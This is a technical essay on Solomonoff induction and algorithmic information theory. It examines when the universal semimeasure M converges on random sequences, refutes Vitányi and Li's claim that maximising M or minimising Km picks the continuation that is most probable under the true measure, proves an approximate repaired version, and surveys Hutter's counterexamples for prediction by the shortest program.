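#### How much randomness is necessary

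M may converge under a weaker condition than 2-randomness. In *Using almost-everywhere theorems from analysis to study randomness*, Miyabe, Nies and Zhang (2014) study a weaker condition, density randomness, for the fair coin. If a program lists strings, the sequences that begin with none of them form an effectively closed set. Such a set has density 1 at a sequence x if the probability that a fair-coin sequence is in the set, given that it begins with the first n bits of x, tends to 1 as n grows. A sequence is density random if it is Martin-Löf random and every effectively closed set that contains it has density 1 there.

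The sequence α fails this requirement. A program can remove everything to the left of α by following α's approximations. Given the first n bits of α, the probability of staying in the remaining set is 1 minus the binary fraction formed by the later bits, which oscillates forever as n grows. Miyabe and colleagues give the same example with Omega in place of α.

Andrews, Cai, Diamondstone, Lempp and Miller proved in 2012 that a sequence is density random exactly when the capital of every gambler of a certain kind converges along it. These gamblers bet at fair odds and never discard money, and a program can approximate their capital from below.

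The disputed step in Li and Vitányi's proof can therefore hold for every universal semimeasure only if the Martin-Löf random sequence is also density random. If it isn't, the capital of some such gambler has no limit along the sequence. Mixing a little of the corresponding semimeasure into M, as Hutter and Muchnik did in their second proof, gives another universal semimeasure, and Zₙ can't have a limit for both. The step then fails for at least one of them, although the forecasts might still converge if Zₙ oscillates slowly enough.

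Density randomness may not be enough for M to converge, because the probabilities M assigns to the next symbol sum to less than 1. Every 2-random sequence is density random, but neither argument shows whether M converges on sequences that are density random but not 2-random.

In a thesis that considers only Martin-Löf randomness, Saarinen asks how much M's failures matter in practice. Saarinen describes α as adversarial, as if built to make M fail, but adds that α is typical of μ and that such sequences could therefore occur in training data. This worry seems misplaced, because data drawn from μ are 2-random with probability one, so the chance of drawing a sequence on which any universal semimeasure fails to converge is zero.

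### Sequences that follow a rule

M also converges on some individual sequences that need not come from any computable measure. Suppose a computable rule fixes some bits and leaves the others free. For example, every even-numbered bit might repeat the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove convergence rates for M's forecasts of the fixed bits, after rescaling the forecasts to sum to 1. The error at a fixed bit is the probability that M gives to the value the rule excludes.

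If a program of k bits decides which strings obey the rule, then for any γ > 1 and on every sequence that obeys the rule, the sum of the γ-th powers of the errors is at most of order k^(2γ)·2^(γk). The errors therefore tend to zero, but their sum can be infinite. For repeated bits, there are sequences on which the sum over the first N steps exceeds a constant times log N/log log N for infinitely many N. On a computable sequence, the sum is finite.

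Suppose the rule is that every even-numbered bit is 0. On some sequences that obey it, the probability M gives to a violation at the next even position tends to zero, but so slowly that the sum of these probabilities diverges and the product of M's forecasts for all the later zeros is zero. Someone predicting with M would grow ever more confident that the rule will hold next time, while being certain that it will eventually fail. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that such sequences have probability zero under every computable measure.

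They get a better bound for classification, where the sequence alternates between arbitrary inputs and their correct labels. If a k-bit program computes the labels within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of the errors to the power γ is at most of order k^(1+γ)·(log k)^(2γ). Their example is distinguishing black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but any realistic distribution over films is very complex, and Solomonoff's bound depends on the complexity of both.

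The proofs of these upper bounds require M to dominate a semimeasure that is derived from a two-player game and might not be a measure. W might not dominate this semimeasure, so the proofs do not apply to W.

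## The claim that maximising M maximises μ

A forecaster who can name only one continuation will usually want the most probable one. Vitányi and Li treat prediction as the task of finding, given the data x, the string y of some fixed length m that maximises μ(y|x). Someone who doesn't know μ can't do this directly, but could maximise M(y|x) instead. Vitányi and Li justify this substitution in one sentence of a proof. That sentence doesn't follow from the ones before it and, taken literally, is false. A slightly weaker claim is true and has a short proof.

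### The step in the proof

*On Prediction by Data Compression*, a 1997 conference paper by Vitányi and Li, gives the same three-step argument as their later article.

1. Let ω be a sequence that is random for μ, and let xy be a prefix of ω.
2. By the ratio theorem, log μ(y|x) − log M(y|x) tends to 0 as x grows and the length of y stays fixed.
3. Therefore, if x and y meet these conditions, "maximizing μ(y|x) over y means minimizing −log M(y|x)".

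Minimising −log M(y|x) is the same as maximising M(y|x), so step 3 says that M and μ have the same maximisers.

Neither paper states this claim as a separate theorem. The numbered corollary that follows the claim replaces M with the lengths of shortest programs and is worded as an "if and only if" that holds with probability going to one as x grows. The theorem in the second edition of the textbook, as Hutter quotes it, concerns only the ratio, not maximising. If we read step 3 as strictly as the corollary, it means that a continuation maximises μ(y|x) if and only if it maximises M(y|x), at least with probability going to one.

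### A wrong choice on a random sequence

Step 2 relies on convergence on every random sequence, which Lattimore and Hutter disproved for all universal mixtures. Their counterexample uses a fair coin, where all choices are equally good. With a biased coin, failure to converge can lead to wrong choices.

Take a coin with θ = 0.7 and build the sequence α as Hutter and Muchnik do, but compare M(x0) with μ(x0) instead of 2^(−n), as in Saarinen's extension. Then M(x) ≤ μ(x) for every prefix x of α, so α is random for this coin. Let ν(x) be the μ-probability of the sequences that begin with x and lie to the left of α, and let

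M′(x) = 0.99·ν(x) + 0.01·M(x).

This M′ is universal. Suppose that α continues with 01 after x. As with the fair coin, ν(x0) = ν(x), and ν(x) is at least μ(x00) = 0.09·μ(x), which is at least 0.09·M(x). Therefore

M′(0|x) ≥ 0.99/(0.99 + 0.01/0.09) ≈ 0.90.

M′ gives tails a probability of about 90% or more when the true probability is 30%. On a random sequence for this coin, the string 01 begins at 0.3·0.7 = 21% of all positions. So at 21% of all steps along α, tails maximises M′ while heads maximises μ.

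Sequences like α have probability zero, so we can exclude them by claiming only that step 3 holds with probability one. We examine this version of the claim from here on.

### Only one continuation occurs

The conditions in step 3 require xy to be a prefix of ω. For each length m, only the continuation y that occurs satisfies this. But a maximum over y compares all 2^m continuations, and the ratio theorem does not cover the other 2^m − 1. Hutter criticised the printed ratio theorem for omitting the prefix requirement. Vitányi and Li include it in their theorem on compression but disregard it when they take the maximum.

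The most probable block under μ is often not the one that occurs. For a coin that lands heads with probability θ = 0.7, the most probable block of ten tosses is ten heads, which has probability 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. At about 97% of starting points, a different block occurs, and the ratio theorem covers that block, not ten heads.

Hutter and Muchnik's worn coin, whose chance of heads on toss n is ½·n^(−3), shows how large the ratio can become off-sequence. Along the all-tails sequence, the ratio of M's probability for heads to the true one grows at least in proportion to n. The ratio is much larger when n has a short description. If n = 2^k, it is at least of order n³/(log₂ n)². For n = 2^20, about a million, that is more than 10^15, ignoring the constant factor.

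Yet both predictors eventually predict tails, because both give heads a probability that tends to zero. Similarly, for any fixed m, both eventually give m tails in a row the highest probability of any block of length m. The worn coin is therefore a counterexample to the derivation of step 3, but not to its conclusion.

Solomonoff's theorem, applied to blocks, implies that M(y|x) − μ(y|x) tends to 0 with probability one for every block y of length m, whether or not it occurs. The distance of the ratio M(y|x)/μ(y|x) from 1 is this difference divided by μ(y|x), so the ratio can stay away from 1 only if μ(y|x) gets arbitrarily close to zero. The probabilities of the 2^m blocks sum to 1, so the most probable block under μ always has a probability of at least 2^(−m). Its ratio therefore tends to 1, even when a different block occurs.

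### Bounds in one direction

On a random sequence, there is also a cruder comparison that needs no convergence. Suppose M(x)/μ(x) never exceeds c along the sequence, as Levin's criterion guarantees for some c. Then for every continuation y,

M(y|x) = M(xy)/M(x) ≥ w·μ(xy)/(c·μ(x)) = (w/c)·μ(y|x).

The numerator uses dominance, which holds for all strings, so it doesn't matter whether y occurs. The denominator uses the bound c, which applies because x is a prefix of the sequence.

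For an upper bound, we have to use these two facts the other way round. Dominance gives M(x) ≥ w·μ(x), but M(xy) ≤ c·μ(xy) holds only if xy is also a prefix. So

M(y|x) ≤ (c/w)·μ(y|x)

for the continuation that occurs. The worn coin shows that no such bound holds for the others, since M can overrate heads by a factor that grows without limit. M can underrate a continuation by at most a constant factor, but it can overrate an off-sequence continuation by any factor.

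These bounds hold from the first bit onwards and for continuations of any length. They also hold on α, where the forecasts of M′ never converge. But they are very loose. With w = 2^(−100) and a randomness deficiency of 10 bits, w/c is 2^(−110).

They also say little about choices. Let ŷ be a maximiser for M and y* a maximiser for μ. Since M rates ŷ at least as high as y*, the lower bound gives M(ŷ|x) ≥ (w/c)·μ(y*|x). If ŷ then occurs, the upper bound applies to it as well, and

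μ(ŷ|x) ≥ (w/c)²·μ(y*|x).

In the numerical example, the factor is 2^(−220). If ŷ does not occur, we get no bound on μ(ŷ|x). To say something useful about M's choice, we need the forecasts themselves to converge.

### Ties

Step 3 can be false even with convergence for every continuation. If μ is a fair coin, every block of m tosses maximises μ, but M generally gives the blocks slightly different probabilities, so only some of them maximise M. The "if and only if" therefore fails in one direction. This failure is harmless because any block that maximises M still maximises μ.

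A near-tie is worse, because even a small error in M's forecasts can reverse the order.

### A mixture that prefers the wrong side for ever

Consider two sources, A and B, that toss coins with a fading bias. On toss n, A gives heads a probability of

½ + 1/(2(n+1)),

and B gives tails this probability. Under A, the chance of heads is 75% on the first toss, 66.7% on the second, 62.5% on the third and about 50.05% on the thousandth. Heads is always more probable, so it is the maximiser for A at every toss.

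Suppose A is the true source, and a forecaster predicts with the mixture ξ = 0.1·A + 0.9·B. Let L be the likelihood ratio A(x)/B(x), which measures how strongly the tosses so far, x, favour A over B. On toss n, heads multiplies L by (n+2)/n and tails divides it by the same number. The forecaster's odds for A against B are L to 9, and A is biased towards heads exactly as much as B is biased towards tails. So the mixture gives heads the higher probability when L is above 9, and tails the higher probability when L is below 9.

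Three heads in a row bring L to 3·2·(5/3) = 10, and the mixture then gives heads the higher probability. If the fourth toss is tails, L falls to 6.7 and the mixture again gives tails the higher probability.

With two ordinary coins, say θ = 0.7 and θ = 0.3, L would soon pass 9 and then grow exponentially. Here, L converges to a finite positive number with probability one. Toss n raises ln L by (1/(n+1))·ln(1+2/n) on average, which is about 2/n², and adds a variance of about 4/n². Both have finite sums over all n, so ln L converges to a finite limit with probability one, by Kolmogorov's theorem on sums of independent random terms.

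If that number is below 9, the mixture assigns tails the higher probability at every toss from some point on, although heads is actually always more probable. Suppose L is 5 after 1,000 tosses. The total change in ln L over the infinitely many remaining tosses has a standard deviation of only about 0.063. For L to reach 9, ln L would have to rise by 0.59, more than nine standard deviations.

This outcome depends on whether the limit of ln L is below ln 9, which is about 2.20. The limit has a mean of about 1.35 and a variance of about 2.46. If we treat it as normally distributed, it is below ln 9 with a probability of roughly 70%.

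A rigorous lower bound comes from √L. Its expected value is a product of the factors (1 + 1/s²)/√(1 − 1/s²) over s = 2, 3, 4, …, so it rises at each toss but stays below 2.60. By Doob's maximal inequality, a non-negative process that rises on average reaches a given level with a probability of at most its largest expected value divided by that level. So √L ever reaches 3 with a probability of at most 2.60/3, or 87%. With a probability of at least 13%, L never reaches 9, and the mixture gives tails the higher probability at every toss.

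The forecasts still converge. On toss n, the forecasts of both ξ and A lie between ½ − 1/(2(n+1)) and ½ + 1/(2(n+1)). For either side of the coin, the ratio of the two forecasts therefore lies between n/(n+2) and (n+2)/n. It tends to 1 on every sequence, both on-sequence and off-sequence, and is within about 0.2% of 1 on toss 1,000. The mixture also dominates A, with a dominance constant of 0.1. So step 3 doesn't follow from dominance or from convergence in ratio, even if the convergence covers every continuation. The claim also fails when weakened to "with probability going to one", because the probability of a wrong choice stays above 13%.

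This example concerns a mixture of two sources, not M itself. M includes A and B among its components, and the same likelihood ratio L governs their relative shares, so B keeps a positive share relative to A for ever. But M also has infinitely many other components, which together might shift its forecast in either direction by more than the tiny difference between A and B. The example shows that convergence does not imply identical maximisers, but it leaves open whether a particular M gives the wrong side the higher probability for ever when A is the true source.

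### How often M can rank two symbols wrongly

Solomonoff's theorem does limit how often M can rank the next symbols in the wrong order. Suppose that at some step μ gives one bit a probability that is g higher than the other's, but M rates the other at least as high. If we rescale M's forecasts to sum to 1, M gives the better bit at most ½, while μ gives it ½ + g/2. The error is at least g/2, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence at this step is at least 2·(g/2)² = g²/2. The expected divergences sum to at most ln(1/w). Hence

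the expected sum of g² over all wrongly ranked steps is at most 2·ln(1/w).

For a coin with θ = 0.7, g is 0.4 at every step. If K(μ) = 100, then 2·ln(1/w) is about 138.6, and the expected number of wrongly ranked steps is at most 138.6/0.16, or about 866.

If the gap shrinks, the bound allows more wrong rankings. In the example with A and B, the gap on toss n is 1/(n+1), and the squared gaps sum to about 0.64. The mixture's bound is 2·ln 10, or about 4.6, so the mixture can rank every toss wrongly without exceeding the bound. If the gap were 1/√n instead, the squared gaps would be 1/n, and their sum would be infinite. M would then rank infinitely many tosses correctly, with probability one. M can be wrong at every step from some point on only if the gap shrinks fast enough for the squared gaps to have a finite sum.

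### The repaired claim

When M reverses a near-tie, it picks a continuation that is nearly as probable as the best one. This suggests replacing identical maximisers with a multiplicative slack. The following claim holds for every universal semimeasure M and every computable measure μ:

*Fix a block length m and a number ε > 0. With μ-probability one, there is a point in the sequence after which every maximiser ŷ for M satisfies μ(ŷ|x) ≥ (1 − ε)·μ(y*|x), where y* is a maximiser for μ.*

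To prove this, let e be the largest difference between M(y|x) and μ(y|x) over the 2^m blocks. Each of these differences tends to 0 with probability one, and there are only finitely many of them, so e does too. Going from μ to M costs at most e, M rates ŷ at least as high as y*, and going back to μ costs at most e again:

μ(ŷ|x) ≥ M(ŷ|x) − e ≥ M(y*|x) − e ≥ μ(y*|x) − 2e.

Dividing by μ(y*|x), which is at least 2^(−m), gives

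μ(ŷ|x)/μ(y*|x) ≥ 1 − 2^(m+1)·e.

Once e falls below ε/2^(m+1) and stays there, the claim holds.

The proof doesn't use the ratio theorem, so it doesn't matter which continuation occurs. It also doesn't require the gap between the best block and the others to stay large. In the example with A and B, tails has n/(n+2) times the probability of heads, so from toss 198 onwards the probability of tails, the wrong choice, is within 1% of that of heads.

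Exchanging M and μ in the argument gives the other half of Vitányi and Li's "if and only if", again in approximate form. A block that maximises μ eventually has an M-probability of at least 1 − ε times the highest one. The claim also holds if we rescale M's forecasts to sum to 1, although a different block may then have the highest probability. It also extends from "with probability one" to every sequence that is 2-random for μ, because the test based on the running total of Hellinger distances works for blocks as well as for single symbols, so e tends to 0 on each of these sequences.

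#### When the original claim is nearly right

If the most probable block under μ always leads the rest by a fixed margin, it eventually maximises M too. For ten tosses of a coin with θ = 0.7, ten heads has a probability of about 0.0282, and the next most probable blocks, with nine heads and one tail, have about 0.0121 each. Once e is below 0.008, ten heads must also maximise M.

A fixed margin also exists for any source with only finitely many distinct block forecasts, such as a finite-state Markov chain, where the forecast depends only on the current state. If several blocks tie for most probable, the margin is the difference between their probability and that of the next most probable block. For such sources, with probability one, every maximiser for M is eventually a maximiser for μ. When there are ties, a maximiser for μ can still fail to be a maximiser for M.

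#### How many exceptions there can be

The repaired claim doesn't say when the exceptions end, and no computable function of K(μ) bounds the time of M's last large error. But we can bound the expected number of exceptions. At each one, y* is more probable than ŷ by more than ε·2^(−m), while M rates ŷ at least as high. M's errors on these two blocks must therefore add up to more than ε·2^(−m). Pinsker's inequality says that the divergence between two forecasts is at least half the square of their total difference over all outcomes, which here is more than ε²/(2·4^m). (It applies to M even though M loses probability, because we can assign the lost probability to an extra outcome that never occurs under μ.) The expected divergences of overlapping blocks sum to at most m·ln(1/w), so

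the expected number of exceptions is at most 2m·4^m·ln(1/w)/ε².

With K(μ) = 100 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 55,000 for single symbols and about 145 billion for blocks of ten. The factor 4^m comes from the worst case, in which the best block is barely more probable than 2^(−m). For the coin with θ = 0.7, the best block of ten has a probability of 0.0282 instead of 0.00098, which reduces the bound to about 174 million.

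### Growing blocks and infinite alphabets

The proof requires that the probability of the best continuation never falls below some positive number. For blocks of fixed length m over an alphabet of A symbols, that number is A^(−m). If the blocks grow with the data, or the alphabet is infinite, there may be no such number.

An additive guarantee still holds for growing blocks. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, the largest disagreement between M and μ about any future event tends to zero. So μ(ŷ|x) falls short of μ(y*|x) by an amount that also tends to zero, however fast the blocks grow. This guarantee is informative if the source is deterministic and the best block has probability 1. But for a coin with θ = 0.7, the best block of m tosses has a probability of only 0.7^m. When m is large, another block's probability can be very close to this and still be a tiny fraction of it.

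A mixture shows what can go wrong. Give weight ½ to the true coin, with θ = 0.7. For each k = 1, 2, 3, and so on, give weight 1/(2k(k+1)) to a source that tosses this coin k times and then prints tails for ever. These weights add up to 1. Suppose we have seen n tosses and the last was heads. This excludes the sources that switched to tails before toss n, and the remaining weight is ½ + 1/(2n). The source that switches right after toss n has weight 1/(2n(n+1)), so the mixture gives a block of m tails a probability of at least

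[1/(2n(n+1))] / [½ + 1/(2n)] = 1/(n+1)²,

however large m is. It gives m heads at most 0.7^m. After 1,000 tosses, the first number is about 10^(−6), and 0.7^39 is smaller. The mixture's maximiser among blocks of 39 tosses is therefore 39 tails, which is about 4·10^(−15) times as probable as 39 heads under the true coin.

If m stays fixed, 1/(n+1)² eventually falls below 0.7^m and maximising the mixture gives the right continuation, as the repaired claim requires. It can give the wrong one when m grows faster than about 5.6·ln n. M also has components that imitate the true coin for n tosses and then print only tails, with weights of order n^(−2) or more, so the proof fails for M when m grows faster than some multiple of log n. Whether maximising M then gives a wrong continuation depends on M's weights, because M also has components that switch to all heads.

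With an infinite alphabet, the same problem can arise for a single symbol. For example, the true source might pick one of the symbols 1, 2, …, n³ with equal probability at step n. As before, the mixture combines this source with others that match it for k steps and then print the symbol 0 for ever. At step n, the mixture gives 0 a probability of 1/n² and every other symbol at most 1/n³. The difference between its forecasts and the true probabilities tends to zero, because all these probabilities tend to zero. But from the second step onwards, the symbol that maximises the mixture's probability is 0, which the true source never prints.

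## Predicting by the shortest program

Vitányi and Li wanted to use the maximisation claim to prove a result about data compression. Many people believe that the better a theory compresses past data, the better it predicts new data, which is one form of Occam's razor. In their 1997 paper, Vitányi and Li announced a general proof that compression is "almost always the best strategy" in prediction.

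Vitányi and Li measure compression by monotone complexity, Km(x), which is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. Km(xy) − Km(x) is then the number of extra bits it takes to print y as well. In Corollary 2 ("Prediction by Data Compression") of their journal article, they state that, with μ-probability going to one as x grows, a continuation y of fixed length maximises μ(y|x) if and only if it minimises Km(xy) − Km(x). Since Km(x) is the same for every y, this means choosing the y with the smallest Km(xy).

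### From all programs to the shortest one

The shortest program that counts towards M(x) contributes m(x) = 2^(−Km(x)). This term can't exceed the whole sum, so −log₂ M(x) is at most Km(x).

Vitányi and Li point out that relying on a single term can be risky. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, and we consider the first value twice as likely as the second. The more likely hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/3, but the best forecast is the weighted average, 4/9.

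For programs that print a finite string and halt, Levin proved that the shortest program contributes at least a constant fraction of the string's total probability. He conjectured that the same holds for M and Km, but Péter Gács refuted this in 1983. The difficulty is easier to see if all possible inputs are represented as an interval of length 1, in which a program of k bits occupies a piece of length 2^(−k). M(x) is the total length of the pieces whose programs print x, and m(x) is the length of the longest one. If x has 1,024 programs of 30 bits each and no others, then −log M(x) is 20 but Km(x) is 30.

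For halting programs, a machine can gather the scattered pieces for x into one long piece, losing at most a constant factor, and so give x a shorter program. This is harder for M because the space for x must also contain the spaces for x0 and x1, and lower bounds on M are never enough to determine how much space a string will eventually need. The machine may reserve room that a string never uses, or reserve too little and have to start again elsewhere. Gács showed that these losses can exceed any constant.

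His lower bound on the gap between Km(x) and −log M(x) grows like the inverse of Ackermann's function, which is tiny for any string one could write down. *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability* (Day, 2009) raised the bound to order log log n for infinitely many strings, where n is the string's length. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) shows that the gap is at most the monotone complexity of the number −log M(x), plus a constant, and therefore at most of order log n.

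On random sequences the gap stays bounded. If μ is a computable measure, a machine can calculate in advance how much space each string needs. It can give x an interval of length μ(x) and divide that interval between x0 and x1. This leads to

Km(x) ≤ −log μ(x) + K(μ) + a constant.

In the other direction, M(x) never exceeds 2^d·μ(x) for any prefix x of a sequence with randomness deficiency d, so Km(x) ≥ −log M(x) ≥ −log μ(x) − d. Km(x) therefore stays within a fixed distance of the ideal code length −log μ(x). It follows that if xy is also a prefix of the sequence, Km(xy) − Km(x) differs from −log μ(y|x) by at most K(μ) + d plus a constant.

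Vitányi and Li state this as Theorem 8. They derive it from their ratio theorem, which is false for individual random sequences. Theorem 8 is still true, because the argument above proves it using only Levin's criterion. The corollary, however, drops the constant. It also compares all continuations of a given length, although the theorem covers only the one that occurs.

### What a constant can hide

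An additive constant in code length corresponds to a constant factor in probability, so one bit is a factor of 2 and ten bits are a factor of 1,024. More data do not reduce this factor, because Km(x) and Km(xy) can each be off by several bits however long x is.

For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, the ideal code lengths are 0.74 bits for heads and 1.32 bits for tails, a difference of 0.58 bits. Km is a whole number, so it can't represent this difference at any single toss. Suppose, as an idealisation, that Km(x) were the ideal code length rounded up. If the tosses so far have an ideal length of 10.1 bits, another head brings it to 10.84 and another tail to 11.42. These round up to 11 and 12, so heads has the shorter program. But if the tosses so far have an ideal length of 10.3 bits, both outcomes round up to 12. In the long run, such ties occur at about 41.5% of tosses, and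 at each of them both outcomes minimise Km although only heads maximises μ.

For the same reason, the conditional probabilities implied by Km can't converge to 0.6. The ratio m(x1)/m(x) is always 1, ½, ¼ or a smaller power of ½, so it is at least 0.1 away from 0.6. Rescaling the forecasts to sum to 1 doesn't help, because the ratio of m(x1) to m(x0) is still a power of 2, while the true odds are 1.5 to 1. The possible forecasts for heads then include ½, 2/3 and 4/5, and the nearest to 0.6 is 2/3. This holds on every sequence and for every universal machine.

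Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity*, proves this kind of non-convergence with probabilities of 3/8 and 5/12, and concludes from it that Corollary 2 is wrong. The corollary is wrong, but refuting it requires showing that the choices differ, which non-convergence alone doesn't do. For example, a forecaster who gives heads a probability of 2/3 instead of 0.6 still picks heads every time.

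### A refutation that works for every machine

The earlier two sources have biases that fade like 1/(2(n+1)), A towards heads and B towards tails. If the corollary were true for both, Km(x1) would almost certainly be smaller than Km(x0) under A for large n, and almost certainly larger under B. Anyone who knew the values of Km could then tell from the tosses which source had produced them, with a chance of error that tends to zero as n grows.

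No method, computable or not, can do this, because the likelihood ratio of A to B converges to a finite positive number. The overlap between the two sources, measured by the sum of √(A(x)·B(x)) over all strings x of length n, equals the product of √(1 − 1/s²) for s from 2 to n + 1, which never falls below √½. By an inequality due to Lucien Le Cam, the error probabilities of any method for telling the sources apart therefore add up to at least 1 − √½, or about 0.29. So at every toss, the "if and only if" fails with a probability of at least 14% under at least one of A and B.

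This argument doesn't depend on programs, so it also rules out the exact claim for M and every other predictor. With M, wrong choices are eventually always near-ties, but this is not guaranteed with Km.

### Do longer continuations help?

Just before the corollary, Vitányi and Li remark that y should preferably be long enough to eliminate the constant's influence, but the corollary requires only that y have a fixed length.

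A longer y makes the constant small relative to the total code length. For the coin with probability 0.6, a thousand heads have an ideal code length of 737 bits, so an error of ten bits is little more than 1%. But to find the best continuation, we have to distinguish it from the second best, and a thousand heads differ from the same block with one tail in it by only 0.58 bits. This difference is the same for blocks of every length, so a longer y doesn't make the "if and only if" hold.

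It does give a weaker guarantee some content. Let ŷ minimise Km(xy) and let y* maximise μ(y|x), both over blocks of a fixed length. Then

M(xŷ) ≥ 2^(−Km(xŷ)) ≥ 2^(−Km(xy*)) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)−constant)·μ(xy*).

We divide by M(x), which is at most 2^d·μ(x), and get M(ŷ|x) ≥ 2^(−c)·μ(y*|x), where c is K(μ) + d plus a constant. M's block forecasts converge to μ's with probability one, so eventually μ(ŷ|x) is also at least 2^(−c)·μ(y*|x), up to a factor as close to 1 as we like.

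Suppose c is 110 bits. For a block of ten tosses, this excludes no outcome, since even ten tails are only about 58 times less probable than ten heads. In a block of 10,000 tosses, replacing a head with a tail lowers the block's log-probability by 0.58 bits, so ŷ contains at most 188 tails. The shortest program then predicts a block that is more than 98% heads, although it may take extremely long before the guarantee applies.

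### Computable sequences

In a deterministic environment, every wrong continuation has probability zero, so the weaker guarantee eventually rules them all out. Corollary 2 is therefore true for computable sequences. Hutter studies how soon the predictions become correct.

If a program of k bits prints the whole sequence, the probability that m gives to the symbol that occurs converges to 1 very quickly. Km never decreases along the sequence, and it rises by at least one bit whenever m gives the next symbol a conditional probability other than 1, so this can happen at most k times. M has no such bound, because its forecasts approach 1 without reaching it.

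But m can also give probability 1 to a symbol that does not occur. It is not a semimeasure, so its forecasts for 0 and 1 can add up to 2. Solomonoff's theorem therefore does not apply to m, even though m dominates every computable measure. Rescaling turns m into a measure, but that measure may no longer dominate every computable measure.

Hutter (2003) described the off-sequence behaviour as unclear in *Sequence Prediction Based on Monotone Complexity*. The 2005 version proves that the forecasts for wrong symbols tend to zero and add up to at most 2^k over the whole sequence. For a sequence with a 500-bit program, this bound allows m to give a wrong symbol probability 1 at each of the first 2^500 steps. Hutter also gives a bound of order k³, but its constant factor depends on the machine and can be enormous.

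He shows this with a machine built for the purpose. An input of 64 zeros makes it print zeros forever. Every other 64-bit input except 64 ones makes it print some number of zeros and then a 1, with a different number for each input. An input of 64 ones switches it to an ordinary universal machine. For the first 2^64 − 2 steps (about 18 billion billion) of the all-zero sequence, the strings 00…00 and 00…01 both have 64-bit programs.

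Hutter counts all of these steps as prediction errors, but they are ties. If the wrong symbol has a strictly shorter program, Km must rise when the correct one arrives, and this can happen at most 64 times on this sequence. The number of errors therefore depends on how one breaks the ties. A coin toss at each tie would be wrong about half the time. M does much better on the same machine because it counts all the programs that still print zeros, not just one. The probabilities it assigns to a 1 add up to only about 64·ln 2, or 44.

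### Noisy environments

In a noisy environment, predicting by the shortest program can lead to the wrong choice forever. Hutter gives an example that works for every universal machine, provided there are three options. The next bit is 1 with probability 2/5. The first option has a loss of 0 if the bit is 0 and 1 if it is 1. The second has a loss of 2/3 if the bit is 0 and 0 if it is 1. The third is a hedge, with a loss of 3/8 either way. The hedge is best because its expected loss is 3/8, while the other two have expected losses of 2/5. But a predictor chooses the hedge only if its forecast is between 3/8 and 7/16, and the rescaled m has no values strictly between 1/3 and 1/2. Someone who relies on Km therefore never chooses the hedge, and their expected loss at every step is 16/15 of the best possible.

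Corollary 2 concerns the simpler decision of naming the next symbol. Here Hutter has to choose the machine, and the basic trick is to delay the output. For example, a machine might copy its input after a leading 1 but withhold every 1 until a 0 arrives. A program that prints x1 then needs an extra 0 to release the output, so it is one bit longer than the program for x0. If the coin is fair, the rescaled m gives 0 a probability of 2/3 and 1 a probability of 1/3.

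A more elaborate version makes this error much larger. Suppose the source emits blocks of 11 bits, choosing each block at random from a list of 1,024. One block on the list is a 0 followed by ten 1s, and the other 1,023 all begin with 1. The first bit of each block is therefore 1 with probability 1,023/1,024.

The machine reads a leading 1 and then a ten-bit code word for each block, but withholds its output until it reads the code word for the block that begins with 0. If x consists of complete blocks, a program needs one code word after those for x to print x0, but two to print x1, one for a block that begins with 1 and another to release it. So Km(x1) is ten bits larger than Km(x0). At the start of every block, minimising Km means predicting 0, which has a probability of less than one in a thousand.

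To make this machine universal, Hutter uses the inputs that begin with 0. On these inputs, the machine skips the next 30 bits and passes the rest to an ordinary universal machine. These programs could reverse the choice only if the ordinary machine compressed x1 to at least 20 bits below the ideal code length of x. The chance that this ever happens is at most 2^(−20), by the same bound that limits a gambler's winnings at fair odds. So with probability above 99.9999%, the shortest program gives the wrong prediction at the start of every block. M, defined on the same machine, still converges to the correct forecast.

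The general theorem covers every way of scoring predictions in which no single action is best regardless of the outcome. For each, Hutter constructs a universal machine and a computable source for which, with high probability, the expected loss from predicting with Km does not converge to the minimum.

#### How much depends on the machine

The machine in this example is contrived, but any program for the ordinary machine also runs on it with a prefix of only 31 bits. Algorithmic information theory usually treats machines that differ by so little as interchangeable, and M's guarantees hold on both. Anyone defending Km by objecting to the contrived machine would have to specify which machines are natural and prove that they avoid the problem.

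Hutter leaves open whether the failure occurs on every universal machine for every such scoring rule. He expects it does, because results in this field typically hold for all universal machines or for none. The argument with A and B and the example with three options both cover all machines. But the wrong choices in the argument may be harmless because the options are nearly tied, and the example works only for particular loss values.

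He does not suggest that Km fails on sequences that occur in practice, and thinks that minor extra assumptions about the environment or the losses might be enough to prove that it predicts well. Km converges in deterministic computable environments, for example, but he considers this class rather small. The source with blocks of 11 bits is about as artificial as the sequence α on which M fails. However, α has probability zero under the true measure, while Km is nearly certain to fail once the source and the machine are given.

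Predictions based on other complexity measures can be even worse. One such measure is K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts. It differs from −log M(x) by at most a logarithmic term, but Hutter describes a universal machine on which K(x0) is always one bit larger than K(x1). Minimising K on this machine means predicting 1 at every step, even if every earlier bit was 0.

Two-part descriptions avoid the problem with whole numbers. One can choose the probabilistic model that gives the shortest two-part description of the data and predict with that model's probabilities. The model can give heads a probability of exactly 0.6, which is not a ratio of powers of 2. Milovanov chooses a model in the same way but adds an extra penalty for complicated models. Hutter reports that he and Jan Poland proved in 2004 that two-part predictions without that penalty converge with probability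 one in noisy computable environments, though the convergence can be slow.

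## Decisions when the predictor only watches

A decision-maker who relies on M will sometimes choose differently from one who knows μ, however much data they have both seen. Whether this matters depends on the extra expected loss from the different choice, which Hutter worked out in a series of papers. If losses are bounded, the extra expected loss from each choice tends to zero with probability one, and proving this requires only convergence in difference.

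Suppose that at each step the decision-maker has seen x, takes an action a, observes the next symbol b and suffers a loss ℓ(b,a) between 0 and 1. The action has no effect on later symbols. Hutter, in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, points out that if the loss function is also known, the best policy is to minimise the expected loss one step at a time. Someone who knows μ therefore takes the action a that minimises

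Σ μ(b|x)·ℓ(b,a), summed over the possible next symbols b.

Someone who relies on M minimises the same sum with M(b|x) in place of μ(b|x). Rescaling M's forecasts to sum to 1 doesn't change the choice.

Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella has a loss of 0.1 in sun and 0.3 in rain, and the sunglasses have a loss of 0 in sun and 1 in rain. If the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.2p with the umbrella and p with the sunglasses, so the umbrella has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 12.5%.

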